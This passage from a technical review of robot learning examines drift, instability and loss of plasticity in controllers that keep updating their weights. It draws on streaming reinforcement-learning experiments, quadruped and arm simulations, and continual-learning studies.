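None of these trials was long enough to detect slow drift by observation alone. RAPTOR's longest flights lasted several minutes, until the battery ran out. In the Rohrs counterexample with a constant disturbance, the gain took about 800 seconds to leave the stable range, so that adaptive law would probably also have passed a test limited to a small drone's battery life.

The argument that these controllers avoid the drift seen in classical adaptive control therefore rests on their structure. RMA's estimate uses 100 steps of history, LocoFormer's memory has a maximum length, and the hidden values of RAPTOR's student stay within a fixed range. These limits hold however long the robot runs, but a controller could still integrate slowly through its own past commands, or its hidden values could gradually move into combinations that never occurred in training.

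In the Cassie trials, Li and colleagues report that walking performance stayed consistent over a long time frame, which matters because joints wear and motors weaken. If the controller's memory is cleared each time the robot is switched on, this result shows that the fixed weights still suit an ageing robot, but not whether the memory still works after running for weeks. To test that, an experimenter could power a drone through a cable, let it hover for several days without a reset, and add the same small weight at the beginning and at the end. If the drone recovered its height more slowly the second time, the experimenter could clear the memory and repeat the test on the same drone to find out whether the memory or the motors had changed.

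## Experiments with controllers that update their weights while running

A controller that keeps updating its weights while running can, in principle, adapt to changes far outside its training range. It also meets the main condition for the drift seen in classical adaptive control, because each weight retains the effect of every past update. Researchers have tested such controllers mostly in simulation. They have seen several kinds of collapse but have seldom recorded enough data to identify the cause.

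### One update after every action

Most reinforcement-learning algorithms store past steps in a replay buffer and base each update on an average over many of them. Streaming algorithms use each step once and then discard it. They need little memory, and their data always come from the plant in its present condition, but their updates are much noisier because they aren't averaged over many steps.

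*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood, 2024) presented a family of streaming algorithms for neural networks. One of them, Stream-AC, trains two networks at once. The actor, or policy, picks each action at random around a preferred value. The critic predicts v(S), the discounted total of future rewards from state S. After each action, the algorithm performs four operations.

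1. It computes the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γv(S′) − v(S), where r is the reward and S′ is the new state. If the critic predicted 50, the reward was 1, the new prediction is 52 and γ is 0.99, then δ = 1 + 51.48 − 50 = 2.48, so the step went better than predicted.
2. It updates an eligibility trace for each network, z ← γλz + g. For the critic, g lists how strongly each weight affects v(S). For the actor, g lists how strongly each weight affects the logarithm of the probability of the action just taken.
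3. It picks a step size α that keeps the update within a limit.
4. It adds αδz to each network's weights. A positive δ raises the critic's predictions for recent states and makes the recent actions more likely.

The trace lets a reward strengthen actions taken several steps earlier. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.8, an action's contribution shrinks by a factor of 0.792 per step, so about 10 per cent of it remains after ten steps.

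The third operation was essential. Elsayed and colleagues also ran a plain actor-critic, without the limit and without their scaling of signals inside and outside the network. They tried 30 settings on each of 50 simulated control tasks, and even with the best setting for each task, it diverged on 35 of them. In an earlier version of the paper, it diverged even with a step size of 10⁻¹¹.

### Limits on the size of a step

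A correction overshoots if it changes the sign of the error it was meant to reduce. If an update takes an error from 2 to 1, it has removed half of it, but if the error ends at −1, the update was too large. Elsayed and colleagues first prevented this with overshooting-bounded gradient descent (ObGD), which uses the step size

α / max(1, ακ · max(1, |δ|) · ‖z‖₁)

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the trace and κ is a constant, typically 2 for the critic and 3 for the actor. Multiplying this step size by |δ| and ‖z‖₁ shows that the absolute changes in all the weights together never exceed 1/κ per update. The link to overshooting is less secure, because it assumes that the network is nearly linear over one step and that certain differences between gradients stay below 1.

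In a large network, ‖z‖₁ sums over many weights, so ObGD changes each one very little. A later revision of the paper therefore limits each weight separately. For each weight, the new optimiser keeps a running maximum m of the size of the proposed change u = δz and then applies a scaled version of u:

m ← max(0.99995m, |u|), change in weight = αu/m

Since m is never smaller than |u|, no weight moves by more than α in one step. RMSProp, a common optimiser closely related to Adam, divides by a running average instead, so a large gradient after a run of very small ones can move a weight by almost 32α.

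The new optimiser becomes too sensitive to noise when the plant is quiet. When the proposed changes u become smaller, m also falls, halving every 13,863 steps. If u shrinks a thousandfold, m takes about 138,000 steps to shrink by the same factor, or 46 minutes at 50 steps a second. After that, faint noise moves the weights as fast as strong signals did before. ObGD avoids this problem because its updates shrink with δ.

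In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) choose the step size so that each update removes a fraction η of the critic's current error. They calculate it by dividing η by the squared length of the gradient. For linear models, this is the normalised least-mean-squares rule from adaptive filtering, a close relative of the normalised adaptive law. They add a safeguard because a very small gradient would otherwise produce a very large change in the weights. For example, if the prediction is wφ, with φ = 0.01, and noise causes an error of 0.01, removing half of that error would require changing w by 0.5. The windowed estimator misjudged the plant for the same reason, when it divided a small disturbance by an even smaller deviation.

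All of these rules limit the size of each weight update but not the total change over many updates. With α = 10⁻⁴, the value Elsayed and colleagues use for the actor, 1.5 million steps in the same direction could still move a weight by 150. Normalisation in classical adaptive control is similar in that it limits the effect of large signals but does not stop parameter drift.

### A quadruped that keeps learning

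A team at Yale University tested whether streaming updates can rescue a trained robot after a sudden change. Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, used a simulated ANYmal C, a four-legged robot that had to walk to within 0.35 metres of a goal. They first trained the actor and critic with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from batches of data. The robot then ran for 500,000 steps in the familiar conditions with streaming updates switched on. After that, they made one of three changes and let it learn for another 1.5 million steps:

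- They set three of the action values to zero, as if the back left leg were stuck.
- They moved the area in which goals appear by 3 metres.
- They changed the friction coefficient of the floor from 0.3 to a printed value of −1.8.

A real coefficient of friction cannot be negative. The negative value may be a misprint, or the simulator may have its own way of handling negative values, so the third test cannot be matched to any real floor.

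Every 10,000 steps, the team paused the updates and measured the success rate over 50 episodes. The table gives the highest and the mean success rate after the change, as percentages averaged over five runs. AdaptiveObGD is a version of ObGD that also scales each weight's step by the recent size of its updates, as Adam does.

| Method | Leg fault, peak / mean | Moved goal, peak / mean | Changed floor, peak / mean |
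|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Streaming, Adam | 18.8 / 8.0 | 10.8 / 2.6 | 3.2 / 0.3 |
| Streaming, ObGD | 93.6 / 64.4 | 80.8 / 30.6 | 42.0 / 11.3 |
| Streaming, AdaptiveObGD | 96.8 / 74.7 | 65.6 / 18.1 | 36.8 / 9.7 |
| AdaptiveObGD with continual backpropagation | 92.0 / 69.7 | 60.4 / 24.6 | 34.4 / 14.7 |
| AdaptiveObGD with layer normalisation | 86.4 / 53.8 | 84.8 / 43.6 | 67.6 / 27.8 |
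| Batch updates (PPO) | 41.2 / 11.1 | 6.0 / 0.8 | 0.4 / 0.0 |

Two remedies for a network's loss of the ability to learn are continual backpropagation, which resets little-used parts of the network, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside it.

The fixed policy was almost useless after each change, and bounded streaming updates restored its performance to a level that no frozen policy in the earlier stress tests matched. It is less clear why Adam did so badly, because the Adam version also lacked an eligibility trace and so differed from the others in more than its optimiser. The team had also tuned it until it no longer collapsed severely during the unchanged period, which may have left its steps too small for a quick recovery. They tuned PPO under a similar constraint. When PPO skipped the unchanged period and could use larger steps, its peak after the leg fault rose to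 49.2 per cent, still about half that of the best streaming version.

### Why the peak flatters the controller

After the leg fault, the best version's success rate peaked at 96.8 per cent but averaged 74.7. Part of the gap arises because the average includes the early evaluations, when the robot was still learning to walk with three working legs. Another part is due to chance, because each run had 150 evaluations of only 50 episodes each. A controller with a constant success rate of 74.7 per cent would, more likely than not, score at least 90 per cent in one or more of those evaluations by luck.

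The same arithmetic applies to the team's measure of stability, the average absolute difference between consecutive evaluations. For AdaptiveObGD after the leg fault, it was 6.7 percentage points. If each evaluation draws its episodes independently, chance alone would give 6.9 points at a constant success rate of 74.7 per cent, so there is no sign that this controller's ability fluctuated between evaluations. ObGD's average difference was 12.4 points, against about 7.6 from chance, so its ability did fluctuate.

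With the moved goal, the version with layer normalisation peaked at 84.8 per cent and averaged 43.6, a gap too large for luck to explain. A robot that failed for the first half of the run and then succeeded would produce similar figures to one that learned quickly and later got worse. Successive evaluations differed by only 6.3 points on average, which makes rapid swings unlikely but does not rule out a slow decline.

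A robot in service performs at roughly the mean score, because it has to work with whatever weights it has at the time. An engineer could save the best weights and switch off the updates, as in auto-tuning. The saved weights would then need another test, because the highest of 150 noisy scores usually overstates how well those weights perform. The evaluations alone took 7,500 episodes per run after the change, which would hardly be practical on a real robot.

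### Decline without a change, and after a recovery

Some of the controllers got worse during the first 500,000 steps, when nothing about the robot or its surroundings had changed. On the quadruped, Vitchutripop and colleagues saw the largest decline with continual backpropagation, probably because that method replaces parts of a network that already works. It was also the first to recover meaningfully when the goal moved.

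The problem was worse with robot arms. With the quadruped settings, every controller tended to diverge rapidly before any change took place. The team had to retune κ extensively for all of them and reduce the rate at which continual backpropagation replaced units. Even then, ObGD sometimes collapsed during the unchanged period.

In the first manipulation task, a robot arm pushed a cube across a table to a goal, which the team then moved sideways by 0.15 metres. After the move, the fixed policies succeeded at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The version with layer normalisation peaked at 78.4 per cent but averaged only 23.3 per cent, because its success rate then slowly declined and settled at about 20 per cent. All four versions the team tested showed the same rise and fall.

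Whatever caused the slow decline in the average probably acted in every run. Sudden collapses at different times in different runs could also produce a slow decline, but that is unlikely here. The mean success of the layer-normalised version had a standard deviation of only 1.8 points across the five runs, and collapses at widely different times would have made it much larger.

In the second, harder task, a humanoid had to carry a box between tables with some of its shoulder and hand joints stuck or weakened. The best version peaked at 24.8 per cent and averaged 12.2 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the fixed policy. Vitchutripop and colleagues suspect that single noisy steps give too little guidance for a robot with so many joints.

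### Learning only after a surprise

A controller can also keep its weights fixed until something goes wrong. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) builds such a system on DreamerV3, an algorithm that trains a world model. The world model is a recurrent network that predicts the next observations and rewards from the current situation and the chosen action. The policy learns mostly from sequences that the world model generates, so the robot needs less real experience.

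In operation, the system predicts the next 15 steps and later compares them with what happened. For an observed quantity x, the error is

e = (1/15) Σ |x̂_{t+i} − x_{t+i}|

The system averages its prediction error over all the observed quantities and calculates a similar error for the reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean, the system starts retraining both the world model and the policy. It uses only data collected since the change, because older data describe how the plant behaved before it. Retraining stops when the prediction errors, the reward and several training measures have settled.

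Much like a dead zone in an adaptive law, the threshold prevents noise from causing updates when the plant hasn't changed. It also has a similar drawback, because a rolling mean follows gradual changes, so slow wear might never trigger retraining.

In simulation, Domberg and Schildbach slowed the three motors of ANYmal's right hind leg to a third of their previous speed. On average over nine runs, the robot walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps, or four minutes. They also show a failed run, in which the measures never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt. A simulated two-legged walker recovered within 10,000 steps after they halved the strength of one joint's gearing, though it still tripped now and then.

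A policy trained in simulation then drove a real one-tenth-scale model car, choosing an action 20 times a second. At first the car drove jerkily and crashed. Its driving stabilised after about eight minutes of retraining, and its reward reached the level seen in simulation after roughly 33 minutes. Socks on the rear wheels then reduced their grip, and the reward fell by about 20 per cent as the car spun out in corners. The policy settled on driving a little more slowly.

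When the socks went on, the prediction error for the car's turning rate, the quantity that mattered, rose sharply. The overall prediction error hardly rose because it was averaged over all the observed quantities. An engineer who relied on that average alone could miss a serious loss of grip, so it matters that the system also monitors the reward.

### Step-by-step updates on real hardware

The model car learned from a growing store of data, so its trial is evidence about repeated batch retraining. Updating the weights after every action is a stricter test, because one bad measurement can immediately affect the next action. Few trials on real robots have updated weights this way. The drone controller of Zhou and colleagues updated a disturbance model at every step, not its network's weights. Vitchutripop and colleagues cite 2024 work by Vasan and others, who used streaming updates to teach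 a robot arm to reach and a Roomba to navigate, both from scratch.

In the most relevant trial, reported in their revised paper, Elsayed and colleagues ran a streaming learner for 11 hours on the Open Ant, a small legged robot, in a laboratory at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The robot had to track a heading, using a camera and sensors on its own body, while its surroundings changed. The trial was far longer than any of the drone flights, and long enough for drift as fast as that in the Rohrs counterexample to appear.

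However, the trial is less informative about drift because the changing surroundings keep the signals varied, which usually protects an adaptive law against it. A better test of drift would have the robot hold one heading on one floor for all 11 hours.

### Do the collapses have the classical ingredients?

Runaway in classical adaptive control requires an accumulating quantity that affects the control loop, an error that keeps pushing it the wrong way, and no effective bound on it. In every streaming controller here, the weights accumulate updates and affect the loop. The published update rules bound each step but do not keep the weights within a region known to be safe. The main uncertainty is therefore whether a persistent error pushes the weights the wrong way.

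A steady disturbance has a weaker effect on an actor-critic than on the law dk/dt = x². If wind lowers the reward at every step, δ is negative at first, but the critic's value estimates soon fall to match the lower reward and δ returns to an average of zero. The classical law subtracts no learned baseline from x², so k keeps rising as long as the wind keeps x away from zero.

But the reward itself can favour a rising gain. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u + d with u = −kx, d = 1 and a reward of −x². The deviation settles at 0.25 when k = 5 and at 0.11 when k = 10, so a learner that maximises the reward will increase k. A penalty on large inputs would not prevent this, because the steady input also falls, from 1.25 to 1.11. With a delay of 0.1, the loop becomes unstable when k exceeds 15.1, and the reward drops. That drop can lead the learner to lower k again, whereas the classical law has no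 mechanism for lowering it. The learner may still end up with a gain close to the limit, where a small change in the plant can make the loop unstable.

A step-size rule can bias the updates it scales. Suppose the actor draws each action from a normal distribution and learns its width. When δ is positive, actions within one standard deviation of the centre narrow the distribution and actions further out widen it. About 68 per cent of actions fall inside that range, but those outside it change the width more on average, so the two effects average out to zero if δ is unrelated to the action. If the rule scales every update to the same size, they no longer cancel, and the width shrinks steadily under a constant positive δ and grows under a constant negative one.

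Sharifnassab and colleagues warn that a step size that depends on the action can change the average direction of learning, though they report that this did not hinder learning in their experiments. The revised Stream-AC mostly avoids this effect by dividing by a slowly changing maximum.

With these differences in mind, the individual failures look as follows.

Plain actor-critic's divergence at a step size of 10⁻¹¹ seems to be a runaway like the high-gain instability of an adaptive law, where the size of the signals matters as much as the adaptation gain. Over 20 million steps, moving a weight by just 1 would require the product of error and trace to average 5,000 in the same direction, and signals that large suggest a runaway rather than slow drift. Scaling the signals and limiting the steps stopped the divergence, which is consistent with this explanation.

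**Decline before any change.** Retuning κ reduced the divergence in the manipulation tasks, which also suggests that the updates were too large. But smaller updates also slow drift, and the unchanged period ended after 500,000 steps, so retuning might only have postponed some of the divergence. The critic could also be a cause, since it was trained on batches and then had to learn from single steps.

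The cube-pushing arm is the hardest case to classify. Classical drift typically leaves performance good for a long time before a sudden instability, and bursting is followed by recovery. The arm's performance instead declined slowly to a steady level, which might happen if noisy updates undid precise movements about as fast as the controller relearned them. Another possible explanation is that the arm kept earning a good reward while leaving the cube just outside the circle that counted as success, since the reward depended on the cube's distance from the goal and whether it stayed on the table. Plotting reward beside success would show whether this happened.

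In the failed ANYmal run, the policy learned inside the world model, and the world model learned from data the policy collected, so each could destabilize the other. Domberg and Schildbach describe this interaction in general but do not trace the cause of the failure.

Streaming updates do not always lead to collapse, even in long runs. In the earlier version of their paper, Elsayed and colleagues ran Stream-AC for 20 million steps on several simulated robots, and it remained stable and kept improving. The robots moved constantly and were often restarted, so these runs, like the Open Ant trial, had plenty of excitation.

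### Measurements that would separate the causes

An engineer could tell most of these causes apart by saving the weights at regular intervals and testing each saved copy with updates switched off.

| Possible cause | What to measure | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Loop gain and delay margin of the saved copies, under constant conditions | They change steadily while success stays high |
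| Steps too large | The same run with smaller steps | The collapse disappears, however long the run |
| Noisy updates | Several learners started from the same weights | Their weights move apart in different directions |
| Bad value estimates | The critic's prediction and the discounted reward that follows | A gap opens before success falls |
| Forgetting | Success after the original conditions return, before any new learning | It is lower than it was at the start |

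Together, the length of a run and the size of its steps give a good idea of how far a weight could move. If every update moves a weight by 10⁻⁴ in a random direction, after 1.5 million updates it will typically be about 0.12 from its starting value. If all the updates point the same way, it will be 150 away. Halving the step size doubles the time a steady drift takes to cover a given distance and quadruples the time a random walk takes.

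Real updates are not independent, which makes them harder to interpret. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) identifies the strong correlation between successive samples as a difficulty for streaming learning, and changes the direction of its updates to reduce the effect. If the noise kept the same sign for 100 steps at a time, the random walk would spread ten times as far as it would with independent noise.

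The weight norm (the length of the weight vector) is easy to log but can be misleading. In a layer with layer normalisation, doubling all the incoming weights leaves the output practically unchanged, so the norm can grow while the loop gain stays the same. A more useful measure for control is how strongly the action responds to a small change in each observation near the operating point. The delay test used on frozen policies would also work on each saved copy of the controller, and the delay margin would shrink before any oscillation appeared.

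The temporal-difference error is a poor measure of the critic's accuracy. If the reward is always 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the true value is 100. A critic that predicts 150 everywhere has an error of δ = 1 + 148.5 − 150 = −0.5, which is small even though the prediction is 50% too high. Comparing the predictions with the discounted sum of the rewards that follow would reveal the mistake.

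Researchers have made some of these measurements, but not all of them on any one collapse. Vitchutripop and colleagues report success rates and how much they fluctuate, but not weight norms or loop gains. They deliberately did not study forgetting, so they never restored the healthy leg or the old goal. Domberg and Schildbach logged the critic's errors, the world model's errors and the strength of the signal that changes the policy. These logs come closest to a test for bad value estimates, but the system stops updating once it has settled, so they give little information about what continued updates would do.

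Elsayed and colleagues report diagnostics of their networks and tests that removed one ingredient of the method at a time. They also changed the floor's friction back and forth under a simulated four-legged robot. Over 60 runs per method, Stream-AC recovered better than PPO and another batch method. Because the old conditions kept returning, the experiment is relevant to forgetting as well as adaptation.

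The quadruped's unchanged period could be extended into a good test for drift. The team could keep the goal in one place, let the robot keep learning for 20 million steps instead of 500,000, and repeat the run at half the step size. Measuring the gain and delay margin of a saved copy of the controller every 10,000 steps would take far fewer episodes than estimating the success rates they already collect.

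## Long-run experiments on loss of plasticity

A controller that keeps updating its weights can fail without becoming unstable. Over millions of updates, its network can become worse at learning, so that a change it could once have adapted to after an hour of training takes far longer or becomes impossible to learn. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It doesn't affect a controller whose weights stay fixed in service, but it can arise when engineers retrain such a controller every month, if they start from the previous month's weights instead of from scratch.

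### Measuring the ability to learn

Loss of plasticity is easy to confuse with forgetting. If a robot learns to walk on carpet and then on ice, and falls when it returns to carpet, it has forgotten. It has also lost plasticity if it then needs much more practice on carpet than a new network would. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, describe loss of plasticity as damage to the learning mechanism, which can occur even in a network that keeps its old skills.

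The usual standard is a new network. Maheshwari, Raisbeck and da Silva (2026), in *AltNet*, count a network as having lost plasticity if training cannot improve it as effectively as a freshly initialised one. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, measure the improvement by the relative gain over k training steps:

gain = (L₀ − L_k) / L₀

L₀ is the error on the new task before training and L_k is the average error after k steps. If training takes a new network's error from 10 to 1 and an old network's from 10 to 6, the gains are 0.9 and 0.4. Dividing by L₀ avoids penalising a network that starts with a small error and so has little left to remove.

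This measure works well when the training data are fixed, but a controller collects its own. A robot that has learned to lie motionless produces no data about walking, so it may fail to improve even if its network could still learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) points out this difficulty and therefore begins its experiments with images.

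Dohare and colleagues trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks did not get harder, so any decline in accuracy had to come from the network. The network reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task it did about as well as a linear network or worse, whatever step size they used.

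### An ant on a changing floor

For their control task, Dohare and colleagues used a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, with eight motorised joints. They trained it to move forwards quickly without wasting effort, using PPO, the batch-learning algorithm also used as a baseline in the quadruped experiments. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between the feet and the floor, so the ant had to adjust its gait.

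PPO did well until the first change, then got worse with each change. Retuning the Adam optimiser slowed the decline but did not stop it. Two other versions, one with a penalty on large weights and one with a method called continual backpropagation, largely kept their ability to adapt. Each result is an average over 100 runs.

A second experiment held the friction constant for 50 million steps. PPO's reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. This collapse is more worrying for a controller in service because the plant had not changed.

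At 50 steps a second, 3 million steps would take about 17 hours, and 20 million would take more than four and a half days. The longest robot trial so far, with the Open Ant, lasted 11 hours, so it would have ended before a collapse like this one began. But such a collapse is not inevitable, since Elsayed and colleagues' streaming learner, Stream-AC, kept improving for 20 million steps on several simulated robots.

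### What changes inside the network

Since the learning rule stays the same, a decline in learning on equally hard tasks must come from the weights. Researchers have proposed several ways the weights could cause it.

**Inactive units.** Most of these networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If z is negative for every input the unit receives, its output and the gradient for its incoming weights are always zero, so it stops learning and can recover only if its inputs change. Dohare and colleagues measured this on 800 tasks made by scrambling the pixels of handwritten digits. At one step size, up to a quarter of the units became inactive. In the ant trained with constant friction, most of the units became inactive.

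The average size of the weights rose steadily in both experiments. Large weights can make the error much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others. If the curvature of the error is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a step size of 0.01 reaches the minimum in the steep direction in one step but covers only 1 per cent of the remaining distance per step in the shallow direction. A step size above 0.02 makes learning unstable in the steep direction.

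**Falling rank.** The rank of a layer's features measures how many independent directions they vary in. One common version is 2 when the features vary equally in two directions, but only 1.06 when one of the two accounts for 99 per cent of the total. When the score is low, many units duplicate one another, so the network has fewer distinct features to build on when the task changes.

In 2024, Lewandowski and others attributed loss of plasticity to **loss of curvature** in the error surface, which is the error plotted against all the weights. They proposed that long training leaves this surface curved in only a few directions, so further training can make progress in fewer directions.

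The number of inactive units, the size of the weights and the rank change together as learning declines, so it is hard to say which is the cause. When Dohare and colleagues used dropout, which switches units off at random during training, all three were about the same as in ordinary training, yet plasticity fell further, so something else must have contributed.

Wang and colleagues proved that a network can have nearly full rank and still be unable to learn. Suppose a layer's features distinguish 98 of 100 situations but are all zero in the other two, so its rank is 98 out of a possible 100. If the network is right in the 98 situations and wrong in the other two, the gradient is zero and training can't correct the errors. In Wang and colleagues' own example, a randomly initialised network that is wide enough removes nearly all the error in one step. An engineer therefore can't use a controller's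 rank to certify that it can still learn. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that the cause of plasticity loss remains unknown, because every proposed explanation has counterexamples.

### Remedies and what they cost a running controller

Continual backpropagation replaces a few little-used units as training goes on. For each hidden unit, it keeps a running score:

score ← 0.99 × score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

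At intervals, continual backpropagation takes the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Removing the old unit changes little because it contributed little, and the new one has no effect until training changes its outgoing weights. New units can't be replaced for a set number of updates, since they would otherwise have the lowest scores. In one of Dohare and colleagues' image experiments, the algorithm replaced about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512. At that rate, a controller that updates 50 times a second would replace a unit every four seconds, so the replacement rate has to suit the update frequency.

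With constant friction, the ant trained with this method and a slight weight penalty kept improving for all 50 million steps. A stronger weight penalty without the replacements reduced the decline, but it made the weights so small that the ant could not settle into a good gait.

The ordinary penalty pulls the weights towards zero. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, this can worsen the fall in rank, and a variant called L2 Init instead pulls each weight towards its random initial value, when the network could still learn easily. In a controller, this conflicts with leakage, which works best when it pulls towards weights known to keep the plant stable, because random initial weights do not control anything. If the signals become uninformative and only the pull remains, L2 Init slowly undoes the controller. A strong pull may therefore preserve the network's ability to learn but weaken what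 the controller has already learned.

Layer normalisation works on the signals instead of the weights. At each layer, it subtracts the average of the units' signals and divides by their spread, which keeps the signals within a normal range even if the weights grow. The evidence is mixed. Layer normalisation helped Vitchutripop and colleagues' quadruped after two of three changes. But in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) report that a network with layer normalisation fell from perfect accuracy to random guessing within 50 tasks. Dohare and colleagues tested a related method, online normalisation, which helped at first but later did worse than no normalisation.

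The most drastic remedy is to reset the whole network and retrain it on stored data. This restores plasticity, but a newly reset controller cannot control the plant. Maheshwari and colleagues avoid this problem by using two networks, one of which runs the simulated robot while the other learns from the recorded data. At fixed intervals, the trained network takes over the robot, and the old one is reset and starts learning again. With one update per step, they swapped the networks every 100,000 steps. Averaged over a million steps of training, their method scored about 38 per cent higher than the same algorithm without resets, and it avoided the sharp drops in performance that ordinary resets caused.

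Switching between two stable controllers can cause instability, and the tests did not cover this risk. The new controller has also never run the plant before the swap. An engineer could delay the swap until the plant is close to its target, as Saccani and colleagues do for weight updates.

### The effect of action noise

During training, PPO, like Stream-AC, draws each action from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. It usually also learns the distribution's spread, σ, which tends to shrink as the policy improves. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that this shrinkage accounts for much of the ant's decline.

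Suppose that the network's output is μ and the action drawn is a. The sensitivity of the action's log-probability to μ is

(a − μ)/σ²

Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient is typically proportional to 1/σ. The curvature is proportional to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the typical gradient becomes 10 times as large and the curvature 100 times as large. Grieco and colleagues proved lower bounds of this form for PPO, under some conditions on the averages involved. They also reset σ every 500 rounds of training on a simulated robot arm, and the gradient and curvature changed with σ at about the predicted rates.

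Rising curvature can make gradient descent unstable even when the step size is fixed. Suppose the error is hw²/2, where w is a single weight and h is the curvature. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and h = 1, the factor is 0.9 and w shrinks toward zero. With h = 100, the factor is −9, so w changes sign and grows ninefold at every step. Adam divides out the size of the gradient, but high curvature can still make it unstable. This instability resembles the high-gain instability of classical adaptive laws, except that the curvature rises while the step size stays the same.

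Grieco and colleagues repeated the changing-friction experiment with 100 random seeds and recorded σ. In standard PPO, σ collapsed along with the reward. The weight penalty and continual backpropagation both kept σ higher. Grieco and colleagues then ran standard PPO without either remedy, but set σ to the values it had taken over time under the weight penalty. The reward was about the same as with the penalty.

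Another run let σ collapse but reduced the step size in proportion to σ². The reward no longer collapsed, but it stayed slightly above 2,000, while the successful methods reached about 4,000. Loss of plasticity in PPO thus seems to combine two problems. Steps that are too large can destroy a working policy, and smaller steps prevent this, but the ant still can't adapt well.

When Grieco and colleagues switched the noise off to test the final policies, continual backpropagation scored 20 per cent lower than the other two methods, which reverses the earlier ranking. They say that σ alone can explain why the remedies work. This claim is too broad, because image classifiers also lose plasticity and have no action noise, but the result is good evidence about PPO on this benchmark.

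They also locked the base joint of a simulated seven-joint arm after training it to reach for targets. Resetting σ to 1 let the policy learn the altered task within 100 rounds, or almost 10 million steps, while policies without the reset did much worse. On the real arm, with the same joint locked, the reset policy scored 0.045 out of a possible 0.1, and the best of the others scored −0.009. All the retraining happened in simulation, so the robot test shows only that the result transferred to hardware. The test covered 50 targets but only one trained policy per method.

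Engineers usually turn off action noise when they deploy a controller, because the noise makes control less precise. But PPO cannot learn without it, so a controller that keeps learning with PPO has to disturb its own plant on purpose, much as Åström's dual controller does when its estimates are poor.

### Plasticity lost before service begins

Many controllers learn from recorded data before they run a plant. This offline training puts no hardware at risk, but in *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) found that prolonging it can make the controller worse at learning later.

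In one experiment, policies learned to steer a simulated ant through a maze, using 250,000, 500,000, 1 million or 2 million offline updates. All four groups performed nearly equally well after offline training, but the policies trained longer had fewer active units. The policies then continued learning while they ran the ant. Those with the least offline training improved the most, and those with 1 or 2 million updates hardly improved. The comparison used 20 random seeds.

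This is a correlation, because long training changes more than the number of active units. A second experiment gives better evidence that the weights matter, because it replaced the policy's weights but kept its behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained a new network to imitate the old policy on the recorded data. In their full method, they kept half of the new network's units frozen at their random starting values until the imitation ended. The table gives total scores on six simulated tasks after 300,000 further steps of learning.

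| Starting point for online learning | Total score |
|---|---|
| The old network | 362.0 |
| A new random network | 401.6 |
| A new network that imitates the old policy | 445.4 |
| The same, with half its units frozen during imitation | 471.7 |

A new network that behaved like the old one learned better, so the old policy's behaviour did not explain the old network's poorer learning. But a new network might also start with more action noise, and Grieco and colleagues' results make that worth checking before crediting the whole gain to active units.

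The experiments were all in simulation, but they suggest an easy precaution. Engineers who plan to let a controller keep learning can save copies during offline training and choose an early one that already performs well. Monitoring performance alone would not reveal the difference between early and late copies until the plant changed.

### Gradual wear and sudden faults

Most evidence for loss of plasticity comes from tasks that change abruptly. For example, scrambling an image's pixels makes most of what a network has learned about their arrangement useless. Few plants change so completely. Liu and Mou asked whether a network also loses plasticity when the changes are small.

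In one experiment, a network had to memorise random labels for a set of images, then new random labels for the same images, and so on. Liu and Mou either replaced the labels all at once or blended the old ones into the new ones in steps. When the labels changed all at once, accuracy fell substantially within about 20 tasks. Making each change in two steps helped somewhat, and with 50 steps accuracy stayed nearly perfect throughout. A text model learning a series of ciphers showed the same pattern.

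Halfway through the blending of labels, every label is equally likely for every image, so the network only has to give the same answer to all of them. Passing through this stage might partially reset the network, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the cipher experiment mixed old and new examples without any such stage.

Liu and Mou also prove, under some assumptions, that gradient descent can adapt to small changes in the task. Training leaves the weights at the bottom of a valley in the error surface. A slight change in the task moves the valley only slightly, so the weights are still inside it and gradient descent takes them to the new bottom. The proof assumes that the valley is bowl-shaped near the bottom, that each change amounts to a small linear transformation of the weights, and that training converges before the next change. The guaranteed width of the valley also shrinks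 with each change, so the changes must get smaller and smaller for the proof to apply.

A test by Dohare and colleagues seems to contradict this result. They gave a network binary inputs and, after a set number of examples, flipped one of a group of slowly changing bits. The network's error eventually rose for every step size and type of unit they tried. But the network had only five hidden units to approximate a function built from 100, so the best weights could change considerably when one bit flipped. Change can be slow because each change is small or because changes are rare, and making them rare does not seem to help. In the scrambled-digit experiment, performance still declined when Dohare and colleagues waited a million examples between changes.

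Real plants change both gradually and suddenly. A filter clogs, a joint wears and a battery drains in steps too small to notice, which is close to Liu and Mou's gradual case. A locked knee, a new payload or a fresh filter is a sudden change. Even then, gravity and most of the machine stay the same, so the old weights are probably more useful than they are for a new set of random labels. The ant on a changing floor is somewhere in between, because the task remained walking but the friction coefficient in Grieco and colleagues' version could jump anywhere between 0.02 and 2.

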